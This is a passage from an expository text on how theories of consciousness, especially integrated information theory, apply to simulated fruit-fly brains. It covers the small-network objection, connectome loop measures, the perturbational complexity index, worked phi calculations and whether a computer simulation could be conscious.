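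### Ways of answering the argument

Defenders of a theory can try adding a further requirement. For example, O'Regan and Noë held that being conscious of what one perceives also requires attention and planning. A driver steers along a familiar road without much awareness, then consciously sees a road sign because she needs it to plan her route. Herzog and colleagues reply that attention can be one extra input from a second small group of neurons. A pocket calculator finds the square root of 2 better than most people do, so skilled cognition is not enough for consciousness either. There is also evidence that attention and cognition can operate without consciousness in people. The reply is strongest if attention is only a signal that boosts one input over another. Route planning is harder to fit into nine neurons, and Herzog and colleagues do not show how to do it.

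Requiring more neurons does not by itself solve the problem of very small networks. Ten billion neurons in a row, each connected only to its neighbours, have no obvious advantage over three. This example shows that size is not enough without the right wiring, but the right wiring might itself require many neurons, just as storing a dictionary requires more than nine on-off switches. A defender of a size requirement would have to say what a large network can do that a small one cannot, and that ability, rather than size, would then be the theory's criterion for consciousness.

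A theorist who ties consciousness to complexity must likewise say which kind of complexity matters, how much of it is needed, and why that amount makes the difference. Even three neurons, each described by one nonlinear equation, can settle into a steady state, oscillate or behave chaotically.

The remaining option is to accept that very small networks are conscious. Victor Lamme, the neuroscientist who developed recurrent processing theory, was willing to grant them an almost vanishing consciousness, and IIT also allows very small conscious systems. But this creates a problem for larger networks. Suppose two separate networks of three neurons each have a faint experience, and they are then connected. There might now be one experience, or still two, or a new one for every group of neurons that interact. Nine fully connected neurons contain 36 pairs and 502 different groups of two or more,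 and a fly's brain contains vastly more. If a theory implies that every loop is conscious, it needs a rule for identifying which loop's experience is the fly's.

*Hard criteria for theories of consciousness?*, a post on the SelfAwarePatterns blog, objects that the test is unfair to most theories. It argues that global workspace, higher-order and predictive theories were meant to explain why brain-like systems are conscious, and that nobody intended them to stand alone. This is a reasonable defence of the theories as accounts of the human brain, but it works only for systems that are already brain-like. Anyone who wants to apply the theories to a simulated fly must therefore first decide whether a network of identical spiking units, with no hunger and no changing synapses, is brain-like enough, which is a question the theories were supposed to help answer.

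The argument also applies, in part, to the indicator method. A system with very few parts could satisfy several of the fourteen indicators if a judge reads them leniently. But a system needs a good deal of machinery to form organised, integrated representations of a scene, or to solve a complex task by using attention to query one specialised module after another. Requiring many indicators at once therefore helps rule out very small networks, although nobody has worked out the smallest network that would satisfy all fourteen.

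### A test for the theories themselves

*Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness* (Doerig, Schurger and Herzog, 2020) made the argument one of four proposed criteria for every theory of consciousness. A theory should explain cases in which the same stimulus is sometimes conscious and sometimes not, such as an image that is hidden by a second image shown soon after it. It should account for the fact that a network without feedback can reproduce the inputs and outputs of one with feedback. It should specify what it implies about very small networks and about the many small networks inside a large one. It should also specify which systems other than awake humans are conscious.

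They applied the criteria to thirteen theories, and clear theories tended to fail differently from vague ones. In its plainest form, global workspace theory would count two outlying neurons connected to a small recurrent hub as conscious. If a higher-order thought is just a second stage of processing that represents the first, then higher-order theories would count any two-stage computer program as conscious. If it is a thought in the everyday human sense, these theories exclude tiny networks but give no way to tell which animals or machines have such thoughts. Attention schema theory also seems to exclude small networks, because modelling one's own attention takes some sophistication, but it does not yet define what counts as a model of attention.

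Doerig and colleagues do not want to discard the theories that fail. They also admit that experiments can't settle where consciousness begins among small networks. Such experiments need a subject who is sometimes conscious of a stimulus and sometimes not, and no such cases exist for small networks. Theorists therefore have no more evidence for drawing the line at 50 neurons than at 50,000.

For fly models, the criterion is most useful as a warning against positive results that are too easy to get. A theory that counts any recurrent network as conscious must also count a simulated fly, a copy of that fly with its connections scrambled, and just two neurons connected in a loop. Its positive result for the simulated fly therefore does not depend on anything researchers learned by mapping the fly's brain.

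### Measuring a loop in the wiring

In November 2026 Kopel proposed a more modest test, a set of conditions that a system must meet if one part of it is to read its own state back repeatedly, as several accounts of consciousness suppose. Failing any condition would rule a system out, but meeting them all would not show that it is conscious, so small networks that meet them don't count against his proposal. One of the conditions can be measured on a connectome.

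Imagine a walker who stands on one neuron and steps to one of its targets, choosing each with a probability proportional to the number of synapses. A *compartment* is a set of neurons that the walker takes longer to leave than to get thoroughly mixed up in. A signal in such a set has time to come round again before it escapes. The two times are

*t*(stay) = 1/(1 − λ₁) and *t*(mix) = 1/(1 − |λ₂|/λ₁),

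where λ₁ and λ₂ are the two leading eigenvalues of the table of step probabilities within the set. Roughly, λ₁ is the chance that a walker who has been inside for a while remains there for another step.

In the MaleCNS map, Kopel searched for the most closed-off set and found 727 neurons, most of them in the heading system of the central complex and the rest in its visual input. For this set λ₁ is about 0.89, so a random walker stays for 9.3 steps and mixes in 4.8, a ratio of 1.9. In the mushroom body, a walker stays for 3.5 steps and would need 16.5 to mix. It leaves random sets of 727 neurons almost immediately. The search used only the wiring, yet it picked out the main circuit in Barron and Klein's argument about insects.

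A search through one animal's wiring will always find something, so Kopel fixed five criteria in advance and tested them on another animal. He chose the thresholds using MaleCNS and FlyWire, registered the criteria and code before opening BANC's connection data, and ran the analysis once. The table gives his results for the heading system, first with all connections and then with only those of at least five synapses.

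| Criterion | Required | All connections | Five or more synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closure: share of walkers lost per step | Below 0.20, and below the mushroom body and the antennal lobe | 0.133 | 0.125 |
| Mixing: staying time divided by mixing time | Above 1.3, and below 1 in the other two structures | 1.40 | 0.84 (fails) |
| Forgetting: how far the starting neuron still shows after eight steps (0 to 1) | Below 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.90 (fails) |
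| Privacy: how far a walker's exit gives away where it started (0 to 1) | Average below 0.37 and at least 0.10 below the mushroom body; over 70% of pairs below 0.5 | 0.307; 87% of pairs | 0.360; 78% of pairs |
| Coupling: how much likelier walkers are to reach the central complex from the mushroom body than from the antennal lobe | At least 3 times | 12.1 times | 8.3 times |

With all connections counted, the third animal met every criterion, though it only narrowly met the mixing criterion. Dropping single-synapse connections lowers the ratio to 1.27, and the mixing criterion fails. The forgetting criterion fails when two-synapse connections are also dropped. In the other two maps, both criteria hold until the cut-off reaches ten synapses or more.

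Kopel traced the weakness to the ring neurons of the heading system, whose connections with the rest of the set have only about a fifth as many synapses in BANC as in MaleCNS. BANC has fewer usable synapses throughout, because most of its synapses end on fragments that nobody has yet assigned to a neuron. He suspects that the ring-neuron shortfall is also a measurement error, but he could not prove it.

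Kopel states that passing the screen is not evidence of experience. The walker moves over a table of synapses, so the connectome file gets the same score as a simulation built from it. That score may even be too high for the simulation, because a single synapse barely changes a neuron's voltage in Shiu's recipe. The single-synapse connections that the BANC result depends on would therefore each have very little effect.

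A running model is better suited to testing another of Kopel's conditions. In living flies, a bump of activity on a ring of neurons marks the fly's heading. From published recordings of flies standing in the dark, Kopel calculates that the bump can distinguish four directions for about seven seconds. In Shiu's model, an input's effect on a neuron fades within a fraction of a second, so a simulated fly could hold its heading that long only if activity kept circulating through loops of neurons. Researchers could check this by setting the bump, removing all input and watching whether the bump holds its position.

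### An index calibrated on people

Doctors already use an index that measures activity instead of wiring. The perturbational complexity index, which Adenauer Casali and colleagues introduced in 2013, is meant to detect consciousness in people who cannot speak or move. A magnetic pulse through the skull disturbs the cortex, and electrodes on the scalp record the response. In deep sleep, the area under the pulse responds strongly, but the response soon fades without spreading. In a waking person, the pulse sets off a series of waves in distant areas, as Destexhe, Goldman and colleagues (2025) describe in *State-dependent brain responsiveness, from local circuits to the whole brain*.

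To turn the recording into a number, researchers go through these steps:

1. They record for about 300 milliseconds after the pulse and estimate which parts of the cortex produced the signals.
2. They mark each place at each moment with 1 if its activity differs significantly from what it was before the pulse, and with 0 if it does not.
3. They compress the resulting table by counting how many new patterns a program meets as it reads through it.
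4. They adjust the count for the size of the table and the proportion of 1s.

The string 0101010101010101 breaks into three pieces: a 0, a 1, and a long remainder that repeats them. The string 0001101001000101 is the same length but breaks into six (0, 001, 10, 100, 1000, 101). A response compresses well if it stays in one place or is the same everywhere, so the index is high only when the response spreads widely and differs from place to place.

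Researchers can interpret the index because they have measured it in people whose state they knew by other means. According to *A Compression-Complexity Measure of Integrated Information* (2016), these included healthy people awake, asleep and dreaming, people under the anaesthetics midazolam, xenon and propofol, and patients with brain injuries. Healthy people can say afterwards whether they experienced anything. *Evaluating the Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation on Disorders of Consciousness* gives the original ranges for patients as 0.19 to 0.31 in a vegetative state and 0.32 to 0.49 in a minimally conscious one. Researchers generally take values below 0.31 to indicate unconsciousness, according to *Segregated brain state during hypnosis*. A score of 0.45 therefore gives a doctor some reason to reconsider whether an unresponsive patient is unconscious. Sinitsyn, Poydasheva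 and colleagues (2020) applied the index to unresponsive patients in *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*.

*Emergent complexity and rhythms in evoked and spontaneous dynamics* (2025) calculates a similar number for models of the whole human brain, using simulated activity in place of the signals estimated from the scalp. But the scale may be completely different. A variant in *Nonequilibrium brain dynamics elicited as the origin of perturbative complexity* gives an average of 130 for simulated brains based on healthy people and 116 for those based on unresponsive patients, so a cut-off of 0.31 has no meaning there. The differences between the model brains also come from the people whose data went into them, so the scores are evidence about those people, not about whether the program is conscious.

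Experiments on slices of cortex in a dish take the index far from its original use. Left alone, a slice produces slow waves like those of deep sleep. When researchers add substances that imitate the chemistry of arousal, the activity becomes irregular and its complexity rises, much as it does when a person wakes. Researchers calculate the slice's score with the same compression step they use for people, but hardly anyone concludes that the slice has woken up. Destexhe and colleagues also describe a simulated slice, a grid of 50 by 50 model neurons, in which complexity peaks when inhibition is near its natural strength and falls when inhibition is stronger or weaker, so a programmer can raise the score by adjusting one number.

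Researchers using a fly model would also have to make choices that are already fixed in the human procedure, such as how many neurons to disturb and whether to record single neurons or whole regions. The step that marks significant activity would hardly work. In people, it separates the response from the brain's constant background activity, but Shiu's network is silent until stimulated, so every spike would count as a response.

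Even if researchers standardised these choices, they would still lack a cut-off, because setting one would require some simulations already known to be conscious and others known not to be. Living flies could supply part of a scale, since they can be awake, asleep or anaesthetised. Researchers could then tell whether a simulated fly responds like a waking one, but not whether waking flies experience anything, since no fly can report on it afterwards.

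## How integrated information is calculated for a small network

Unlike the perturbational complexity index, integrated information theory (IIT) offers a calculation that doesn't have to be calibrated on people known to be conscious or unconscious. Under IIT, if you know how each part of a network affects the others, you can in principle calculate whether the network is conscious, how conscious it is, and what its experience is like. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues set out the current version of the method in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022), and revised some details before its journal publication in 2023. The calculation can be done by hand for two units, but no computer could finish it for the 302 neurons of a worm.

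IIT starts from experience rather than from the brain. Suppose a woman wakes up and sees her bed against a white wall. Her experience exists for her, and it is one particular experience. She sees the room as a whole, rather than its left half separately from its right. Her experience includes the scene in front of her but nothing behind her head, and it has parts that are related to one another, such as the bed and the room it stands in. Albantakis and colleagues believe that every possible experience has these five features, and that each corresponds to a condition on physical systems. The system must affect itself, specify one particular past and future state, lose something however it is divided, have definite borders, and contain parts whose causes and effects overlap. They regard these conditions as necessary and sufficient for consciousness. That claim is controversial, but a reader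 can follow the calculation without accepting it.

### The procedure

The calculation has six steps:

1. List the units and the states each can take. Then write a transition table, which gives the probability of every possible next state for every state the network could be in now. These probabilities have to come from setting the network to each state in turn, because a network left to itself may never visit most of them.
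2. Note the current state and choose a set of units to test. Treat all other units as background.
3. Find the next state and the previous state that the set's current state points to most strongly.
4. Cut the set into parts in every allowed way, replace each severed connection with random noise, and work out how much weaker the links to those two states become.
5. Find the cut that does the least damage for its size. The loss it causes is the set's *system integrated information*, written φₛ and often called "small phi".
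6. Repeat this for every other set of units. The set with the largest φₛ is a *complex*, and IIT attributes an experience to it. No set that overlaps with it can be conscious. The search then continues among the units that remain.

Step 3 uses a quantity called intrinsic information. For the next state it is

p(next | now) × log₂ [ p(next | now) / p(next) ],

where p(next) is the probability of that next state averaged over all possible starting states, each counted equally. The logarithm measures how much likelier the current state makes the outcome. The factor in front reduces the result when the outcome is uncertain. Albantakis and colleagues measure it in "ibits", or intrinsic bits, because these values do not simply add up as ordinary bits do.

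The loss in step 4 has the same form, with the probability after the cut in place of the average:

φ = p(next | now) × log₂ [ p(next | now) / p_cut(next | now) ].

A matching formula measures the loss for the previous state, and the calculation uses the smaller of the two losses. A cut may sever only the connections into a part, only those out of it, or both. One-way cuts matter because IIT does not count a unit as part of a system if it sends signals to the other units but receives none from them.

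Step 5 needs a correction for size. Cutting off a single unit severs few connections, so without a correction it would often look like the least damaging cut, even in a network with an obvious split down the middle. The procedure divides each loss by the largest number of connections that such a cut could sever, and chooses the cut with the smallest result. *System Integrated Information* (2022), which introduced φₛ, calls this cut the system's "weakest link". The value of φₛ is the original loss for that cut, before the division.

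### Two units in a loop, and two in a line

Take two on-off units, A and B, each of which copies the other's last state. If A is on and B is off (written 10), the next state is certain to be 01. Averaged over the four possible starting states, the probability of 01 is 1/4. The intrinsic information is therefore 1 × log₂(1 ÷ 1/4) = 2 ibits.

If the connection from B to A is cut, A receives a random signal and has an even chance of taking the right state, while B still copies A correctly. The probability of 01 falls from 1 to 1/2, a loss of one ibit.

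In the second network, B copies A, but A's next state is 0 or 1 with equal probability, regardless of the current state of either node. From state 10, the next state is 01 or 11, each with probability 1/2. The table shows how each cut affects both networks.

| Severed connection | Loop: probability of the next state | Loop: loss in ibits | One-way pair: probability of the next state | One-way pair: loss in ibits |
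|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | – | 1/2 | – |
| B to A | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| A to B | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1/4 | 2 | 1/4 | 0.5 |

In the one-way pair, cutting from B to A loses nothing because B has no connection to A. This cut is the weakest link, so φₛ is zero. For the same reason, φₛ is always zero for a network as a whole if signals from at least one unit cannot reach some other unit, although a smaller loop inside the network may have a positive value.

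The loop has a φₛ of 2 ibits. Severing one connection loses one ibit out of a possible one, and severing both loses two out of a possible two, so all three cuts tie after the correction for size. Albantakis and colleagues break ties by choosing the cut with the largest loss before that correction, which here is the cut that severs both connections. The calculation for the previous state gives the same figures. Neither unit affects itself directly, so each has a φₛ of zero alone, and the pair is the complex.

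A published example supports this reading of the tie rule. In a ring of six units, each copies its neighbour correctly with a probability of about 0.982. The least damaging cut divides the ring into two halves of three. Severing one of the two links between them loses 0.87 ibits, and severing both loses just under 1.75. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* gives 1.74, so it uses the larger loss. The paper lists the treatment of ties as an open choice, and in the smallest possible loop this choice doubles the result.

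Noise also lowers the value quickly. If each unit in the two-unit loop copies the other correctly only nine times in ten, φₛ falls from 2 to 1.37 ibits, since

2 × 0.9² × log₂(1.8) = 1.37.

When a tenth of the copies are wrong, the network thus loses almost a third of its integrated information. The integrated information falls to zero when only five copies in ten are correct, which is the rate expected by chance.

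According to IIT, two units that copy each other have minimal experience, while two units in a line have none. Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014), in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, state that simple systems can be minimally conscious and complicated ones unconscious. They therefore accept the result that Herzog and colleagues, in their small-network argument, treat as a reason to reject a theory.

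### The total for the whole structure

φₛ decides which set of units is conscious. The theory uses a separate number, Φ or "big phi", for how much consciousness that set has. To find it, a researcher takes the complex and examines every group of units inside it, down to single units.

A group contributes a *distinction* if its current state makes an irreducible difference to some past and some future state of units in the complex. Distinctions form a *relation* when their causes or effects concern the same units in the same state. The cause and effect of a single distinction can also overlap in this way. Each distinction and relation has a value in ibits, and Φ is the sum of these values.

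The two-unit loop can again be worked by hand. If A is on, B must have been on a step ago and will be on a step from now, which gives A a distinction worth 1 ibit. B has another. The two units taken together add nothing, because their joint effect divides cleanly into the two separate copies. A's cause and effect both concern B in the state "on", so they overlap and form a relation worth 1 ibit, and the same goes for B. The total is

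Φ = 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 ibits.

For the ring of six units, with one unit on and five off, the same method gives six distinctions of 0.956 ibits each and four relations of 0.478 ibits each. The sum is 7.65 ibits, which matches the published figure. The ring has few relations because each unit affects only one neighbour.

More varied wiring can produce a much higher Φ. Chandaria and colleagues illustrate this with two networks of six on-off units, adapted from the work on IIT 4.0. One, with mostly one-way connections, has a Φ of 0.48 ibits. The other, a lattice in which differently connected units have partly overlapping inputs and outputs, has a Φ of 11,452 ibits. The lattice has only 27 of a possible 63 distinctions, but more than 1.5 million relations among them, which must account for most of its Φ. If Φ measures the quantity of consciousness, the lattice has about 24,000 times as much as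 the other network. Nobody has an exact Φ for a person or a fly, so there is no familiar value to compare with 11,452.

Neither φₛ nor Φ can be determined from what a device does, which matters when the device is a computer simulating a brain. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* describes three devices, each with three internal units, that count eight coins before opening a gate. All three respond identically to coins and step through an equivalent cycle of eight internal states. The first two both have a φₛ of 2 ibits, but their Φ values are 21.01 and 3.64, because the wiring of the first supports more distinctions and relations. The third has a φₛ of zero and splits into three tiny complexes.

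### Borders, modules and silent units

Searching all possible sets of units can exclude much of a network that seems to work as a whole. In another six-unit example, the whole network has a φₛ of 0.15, but four of its units alone have a φₛ of 0.27. The theory therefore attributes the main experience to those four. The other two form a second complex with a low value, no matter how much they affect the network's output.

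A network made of three strongly connected pairs, with weak links between the pairs, separates into three complexes of two units each. Proponents of IIT use this result to explain why the human cerebellum seems to contribute nothing to consciousness, although it has several times as many neurons as the cortex. The cerebellum is highly modular, so they expect it to form many small complexes instead of one large one. This explanation fits what neurologists know about the cerebellum, but it rests on an analogy with a six-unit network rather than a calculation for the cerebellum itself.

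In a simulated fly, too, some smaller group of neurons might have a higher φₛ than the entire network, even if the network's φₛ is positive. Someone who claims on the basis of IIT that "the fly" is conscious would have to show that the set with the highest φₛ is large, and that the network does not separate into thousands of tiny complexes.

IIT also treats a silent unit differently from a disabled one. In a five-unit example, the network has a Φ of 22.26 when units A, B and E are on. Switching E off lowers Φ somewhat but leaves the number of distinctions at 23, because E could still have been on, so its being off makes a difference to the other units. If E is instead fixed permanently off, a recording at that moment would show the same pattern of activity, but E is no longer part of the complex and Φ drops to 3.35.

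According to integrated information theory, a network can be conscious while none of its neurons are firing, provided that they are able to fire. If simulated neurons are the right units to analyse, a lack of firing in Shiu and colleagues' fly model is therefore not enough to rule out experience.

### One symbol, several definitions

Results from different years are hard to compare because the definition of Φ has changed. The first version of the theory dealt only with systems whose statistics stay constant over time, and the second made the value depend on the system's current state. In the 2014 version, Oizumi and colleagues measured how much a network's whole structure of causes and effects changes under the least damaging cut. In version 4.0, the cut determines φₛ, and Φ is a sum. Chandaria and colleagues still describe Φ as what a system loses when one splits it in the best way, which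 fits the 2014 definition better than the definition used to calculate their figure of 11,452.

Even within version 4.0, the Φ values changed between the preprint and the published paper. Φ rose from 6,747 to 11,452 for the six-unit lattice and from 10.79 to 22.26 for the five-unit network. Refining a mathematical theory before publication is normal, but this refinement also reversed the effect of switching E off in the five-unit network, which raises Φ in the preprint and lowers it in the published paper.

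The calculation may change again. *Intrinsic cause-effect power* (2025) adds two quantities, differentiation and specification, and defines a system's integrated information as the smallest of four values instead of two. A reported Φ value means little unless the report states which version of the calculation was used.

### Why exact values stop at a few units

The obstacle to analysing larger networks is the number of possible cuts. A network of *n* units can be divided into two groups in 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways, which is 31 for six units and about 4 × 10⁹⁰ for the 302 neurons of *C. elegans*. The procedure also has to test every smaller set of units, each with its own divisions, as the last column shows.

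| Units | Possible on-off states | Ways to split the whole network in two | Two-way splits of all candidate sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 64 | 31 | 301 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 511 | 28,501 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 524,287 | 1.7 billion |
| 302 | 8 × 10⁹⁰ | 4 × 10⁹⁰ | 6 × 10¹⁴³ |

A computer that checked a billion splits a second would need 18 years to check every way of dividing a network of 60 units into two parts. For 100 units, it would need far longer than the age of the universe. The full calculation would take even longer, because the procedure also allows cuts into three or more parts and a choice of direction for each part.

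The number of relations grows even faster. Six units could have up to 2⁶³ − 1 of them, or about 9 × 10¹⁸. This is less of a problem because a formula gives the sum of their values without listing them, but no such formula removes the search for the weakest link.

Researchers also need the transition table before they can begin. To get it from a living worm, they would have to put the nervous system into each of its possible states and record which state follows. Each of these experiments is easy in a simulation, since a programmer can set any neuron to any value, but there would still be 8 × 10⁹⁰ of them.

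A spiking model raises a further difficulty because the method assumes units with a finite number of states that change in discrete steps. The neurons in Shiu's model have voltages that vary continuously and spikes that arrive after a delay, so someone would have to decide what counts as a state. Albantakis and colleagues mention several possibilities, such as recording whether a neuron fired at all within a tenth of a second, or sorting its activity into four levels. On their theory, the right choice is the one that gives the largest φₛ, and it might treat groups of neurons as single units. Finding it would mean repeating the whole calculation for every way of grouping neurons and dividing up time.

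### What the substitutes measure

Nobody can compute φₛ or Φ for a realistic network, so researchers use proxies. These differ in how much of the original idea they keep.

The simplest check is for loops. If signals cannot get from every neuron in a set to every other, the set's φₛ is zero and no further calculation is needed. Nearly all the neurons that Kopel analysed in the BANC map pass this check as a single set, and the other 2,647 cannot belong to any complex that includes neurons from that set. Passing the check does not show how large a set's φₛ is.

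Other shortcuts keep the formula but test fewer cuts. The "cut one" approximation considers only cuts that isolate a single unit. For 302 neurons that means a few hundred cuts, which is feasible. But it can miss the least damaging cut in a network like the one made of three pairs, where that cut runs between the pairs and isolating one unit breaks a strong connection. The approximation would then give too high a value and merge three separate complexes into one.

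A proxy based on recorded activity departs more fundamentally from IIT's calculation, which counts every possible state equally, including those that never occur. A recording contains only the states that did occur. If both units in the two-unit loop start on, each keeps copying the other and both stay on. The recording never changes, so any measure of how much information one moment carries about the next is zero, yet φₛ is still 2 ibits. The opposite error is also possible. Two units that both copy a third, but have no connection with each other, produce identical recordings. Someone who recorded only those two might conclude that they were integrated, although the φₛ of the pair is zero.

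The perturbational complexity index avoids part of this problem because researchers disturb the brain instead of only observing it, but they do not search for a weakest link or for the borders of a complex. Supporters of IIT cite the success of such indexes in telling conscious from unconscious people as evidence for the theory. This success gives IIT some support, since the theory predicts that integration should fall in dreamless sleep and under anaesthesia. But other theories that connect consciousness with widespread, varied activity predict much the same, so the results do not favour IIT over them.

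*Graph neural networks for integrated information and major complex estimation* uses machine learning, specifically neural networks designed for data about connections, to estimate integrated information and locate the main complex. Exact values are available only for very small networks, so nobody could directly check such an estimate for a network the size of a worm's or a fly's nervous system.

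### A spiking network that moves a robot's eyes

*Information integration based predictions about the conscious states* (Gamez, 2010) was one of the earliest attempts to apply the theory to a large artificial network with a body. Gamez analysed a spiking network of about 18,000 neurons and 700,000 connections that controlled the eye movements of a virtual robot. The network included models of emotion and imagination, which it used to avoid looking at stimuli classed as "negative".

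Gamez turned Tononi's theory, as it then stood, into a formal definition. He then recorded the network's activity, analysed the network for information integration, and combined the results to predict how consciousness would be distributed among the neurons at each time step. The network's 18,000 neurons can be split into two groups in more than 10⁵⁴⁰⁰ ways, so the analysis cannot have covered them all.

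The result is a detailed set of predictions about where in the network experience would occur if Tononi's account were correct. These predictions are not evidence that the network had any experience, and the network could not confirm or contradict them by reporting what it saw. They also can't be compared directly with the values given above, because the definition of integrated information has changed so much since 2010. Gamez presents the work as a demonstration that researchers can use a particular theory to analyse an artificial system, and suggests applying the approach to biological systems later.

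His use of the words "emotion" and "imagination" should not influence the conclusion either. He uses them to name parts of the network by their roles in steering the eyes. The analysis is based on how the neurons are connected and how they affect one another, so the result would be the same if he had given those parts other names.

### Evolved creatures and anaesthetised flies

Integrated information can also be calculated for simulated creatures if the networks controlling them are small enough. *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats Exposed to Environments of Increasing Complexity* (2014), by Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues, describes "animats" controlled by small networks of logic gates. The animats played a game resembling Tetris, in which they had to catch falling blocks of some sizes and avoid others. Their networks changed by random mutation, and the better players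 left more offspring.

As the animats adapted, their integrated information rose, and it rose more in environments where they had to remember what they had sensed earlier. This is likely because they had few sensors and internal parts, and a network that feeds signals back can use the same parts to store past inputs and combine them with current ones.

Skill is not always a sign of integration. Given enough parts, a network without feedback can produce any behaviour that a network with feedback produces in discrete steps, and would still have a φₛ of zero. Good play is linked to high integration in creatures limited to a small brain, but the link would be much weaker in a program with millions of spare units.

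In *Integrated information structure collapses with anesthetic loss of conscious arousal in Drosophila melanogaster*, Leung, Cohen and colleagues (2021) applied the calculation to electrical recordings from fruit flies that were awake and then under general anaesthesia. They analysed four channels at a time to keep the calculation manageable. In waking flies, they found integrated interactions across the brain, which collapsed into isolated clusters under anaesthesia. The full pattern of interactions distinguished the two states more accurately than the single summary number did.

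The change is in the direction IIT predicts, and the waking pattern could not come from a brain in which signals travel only one way. But each channel combines the activity of many neurons, and Leung and colleagues estimated the transition probabilities from recordings, not by setting the brain to each state. Their result is therefore itself a proxy for the fly's Φ. Shiu's fly model has no waking or anaesthetised state, so anyone repeating the comparison in it would first have to decide how to simulate anaesthesia.

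## What integrated information says about a brain simulated on a computer

Integrated information theory assigns Φ to physical parts that affect one another, and a simulated neuron is not a part of the computer in the way that a transistor is. Even if a future method could calculate a high Φ from the connections among the 127,400 neurons in Shiu and colleagues' fly model, the theory would not support the conclusion that the computer running the model has that much consciousness. As Chandaria and colleagues explain, a program's logic can be highly integrated while the hardware that carries it out is not.

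This wiring-diagram error is easy to make because the calculation itself may be correct. It gives the Φ that a physical network with those connections would have. Gamez's predictions should be read this way, since they concern the simulated neurons that steered his virtual robot's eyes. Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, use the phrase "(simulated) integrated information" when describing animats that evolved to run mazes.

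### From the wiring diagram to the transistors

Tononi and Koch argue that simulating a brain on a computer does not produce consciousness, just as simulating a giant star does not bend space-time around the computer. This resembles Searle's remark about digestion, but they also explain how to assess the computer itself, which they accept is as real as a brain. Their method is to take its physical components, such as transistors, work out how each constrains the others, and search for complexes at every scale of space and time.

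They suspect that this search would find many tiny complexes with low Φ and no large one. A transistor exchanges signals with only a few others, while a neuron in the MaleCNS map has hundreds of synapses. They also expect the computer's causal power to peak at the very short timescale of its clock. The tiny complexes would not combine into a fly's experience. In one of their examples, five small complexes each have a Φ of 0.19 and the larger system they form has a Φ of only 0.03, so under IIT there are five faint experiences and none for the larger system.

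A very small program shows how a loop can disappear from the hardware. In the two-unit loop of the previous section, A and B copy each other and have a φₛ of 2 ibits. A computer that changes one memory cell at a time can simulate them with cells *a* and *b* and a spare cell *c*, by repeating three instructions:

1. Copy *a* into *c*.
2. Copy *b* into *a*.
3. Copy *c* into *b*.

After each round, *a* and *b* have swapped values, as A and B do in a single step. The counter that selects the next instruction affects the cells, but they never affect it, so no complex can contain both the counter and a cell. A cell that keeps its value affects its own next state, which counts as 1 ibit only if the cell also kept its value during the previous instruction, because IIT uses the smaller of the losses for past and future.

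| Moment | Cell just overwritten | Cell about to be overwritten | Only complex among the cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before instruction 1 | *b* | *c* | *a*, 1 ibit |
| Before instruction 2 | *c* | *a* | *b*, 1 ibit |
| Before instruction 3 | *a* | *b* | *c*, 1 ibit |

At this scale *a* and *b* never form a complex, because they never affect each other at the same moment. The wiring diagram of the simulated loop still gives 2 ibits.

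This result may not hold over longer time steps. IIT allows larger units that update over several small time steps, and *a* and *b* do affect each other over three instructions. But Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025) say in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* that such a unit must have intrinsic causal power of its own. Otherwise a theorist could assemble an integrated whole from parts that lack this power. The table does not prove that the loop is gone at every scale, because deciding whether the slower versions of *a* and *b* qualify would take a further calculation.

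Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, applied IIT to a more realistic machine, a basic computer that stores its program in memory. They built it from simple on-off units and had it simulate another system of such units with full functional equivalence. The two systems did the same things, but by IIT's principles they did not have the same experience, whatever the simulated system did. A more lifelike fly program would therefore not change IIT's conclusion. Findlay and colleagues are more cautious about brains, writing that a computer could "possibly" simulate even our neurons without replicating our experience.

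Marshall and colleagues, whose team includes Tononi, claim only that computers are not conscious in virtue of the functions they perform. They say that researchers have not yet studied whether computers could be conscious in virtue of their physical causal power. Tononi and Koch's expectation of "next to nothing" is an informed guess about commercial machines, because nobody has carried out the full analysis on one.

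### Running the fly on a neuromorphic chip

Proponents of IIT accept that an electronic device with connections and dynamics like a brain's could be conscious. On their view, a simulated fly therefore seems more likely to be conscious on a neuromorphic chip, which borrows features of nervous systems, than on a laptop. If engineers gave every model neuron its own circuit and every connection its own physical link, the wiring diagram would describe the hardware, and calculating Φ from the diagram would be a reasonable first approximation rather than an error.

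The twelve Intel chips that have already run Shiu's model, however, are digital. Each core stores the values of many model neurons and updates them in turn, and spikes travel as messages over links that many neurons share. Neurons that are separate in the diagram therefore share hardware on the chip, though less than they do in an ordinary computer. A researcher would have to analyse the cores and links themselves, and might find anything from one large complex to thousands of small ones.

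Even if the chip had one circuit per neuron, the size of its main complex would remain unknown. Any experience the chip had would depend on its own causal structure, and might not resemble a fly's because the model leaves out so much of the fly.

A laptop and a neuromorphic chip could run the same model of a fly's brain, produce the same spikes and move the same virtual legs, yet IIT might attribute an experience to only one of them. Much of the criticism of the theory concerns this kind of difference, which no one could detect by observing the fly's behaviour.

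### Twin Tononi

In *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London presses the criticism with a version of Chalmers's replacement argument. He imagines that tiny robots take over Tononi's neurons one at a time, without Tononi's knowledge, and pass their signals to an external computer. Once two connected neurons have moved to the computer, the connection between them moves too, so the physical feedback loops that IIT requires gradually vanish.

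The result is Twin Tononi, who behaves exactly as Tononi would, defending IIT and insisting that he is conscious. Then somebody shows him a scan of his inactive neurons. He can refuse to believe the scan, deny that he is conscious, or give up the claim that a simulated brain feels nothing. Shanahan expects him to give up the claim, since Tononi and Koch regard one's own consciousness as the one thing a person can be certain of. To keep the claim, they have to say that Twin Tononi is mistaken about his own consciousness.

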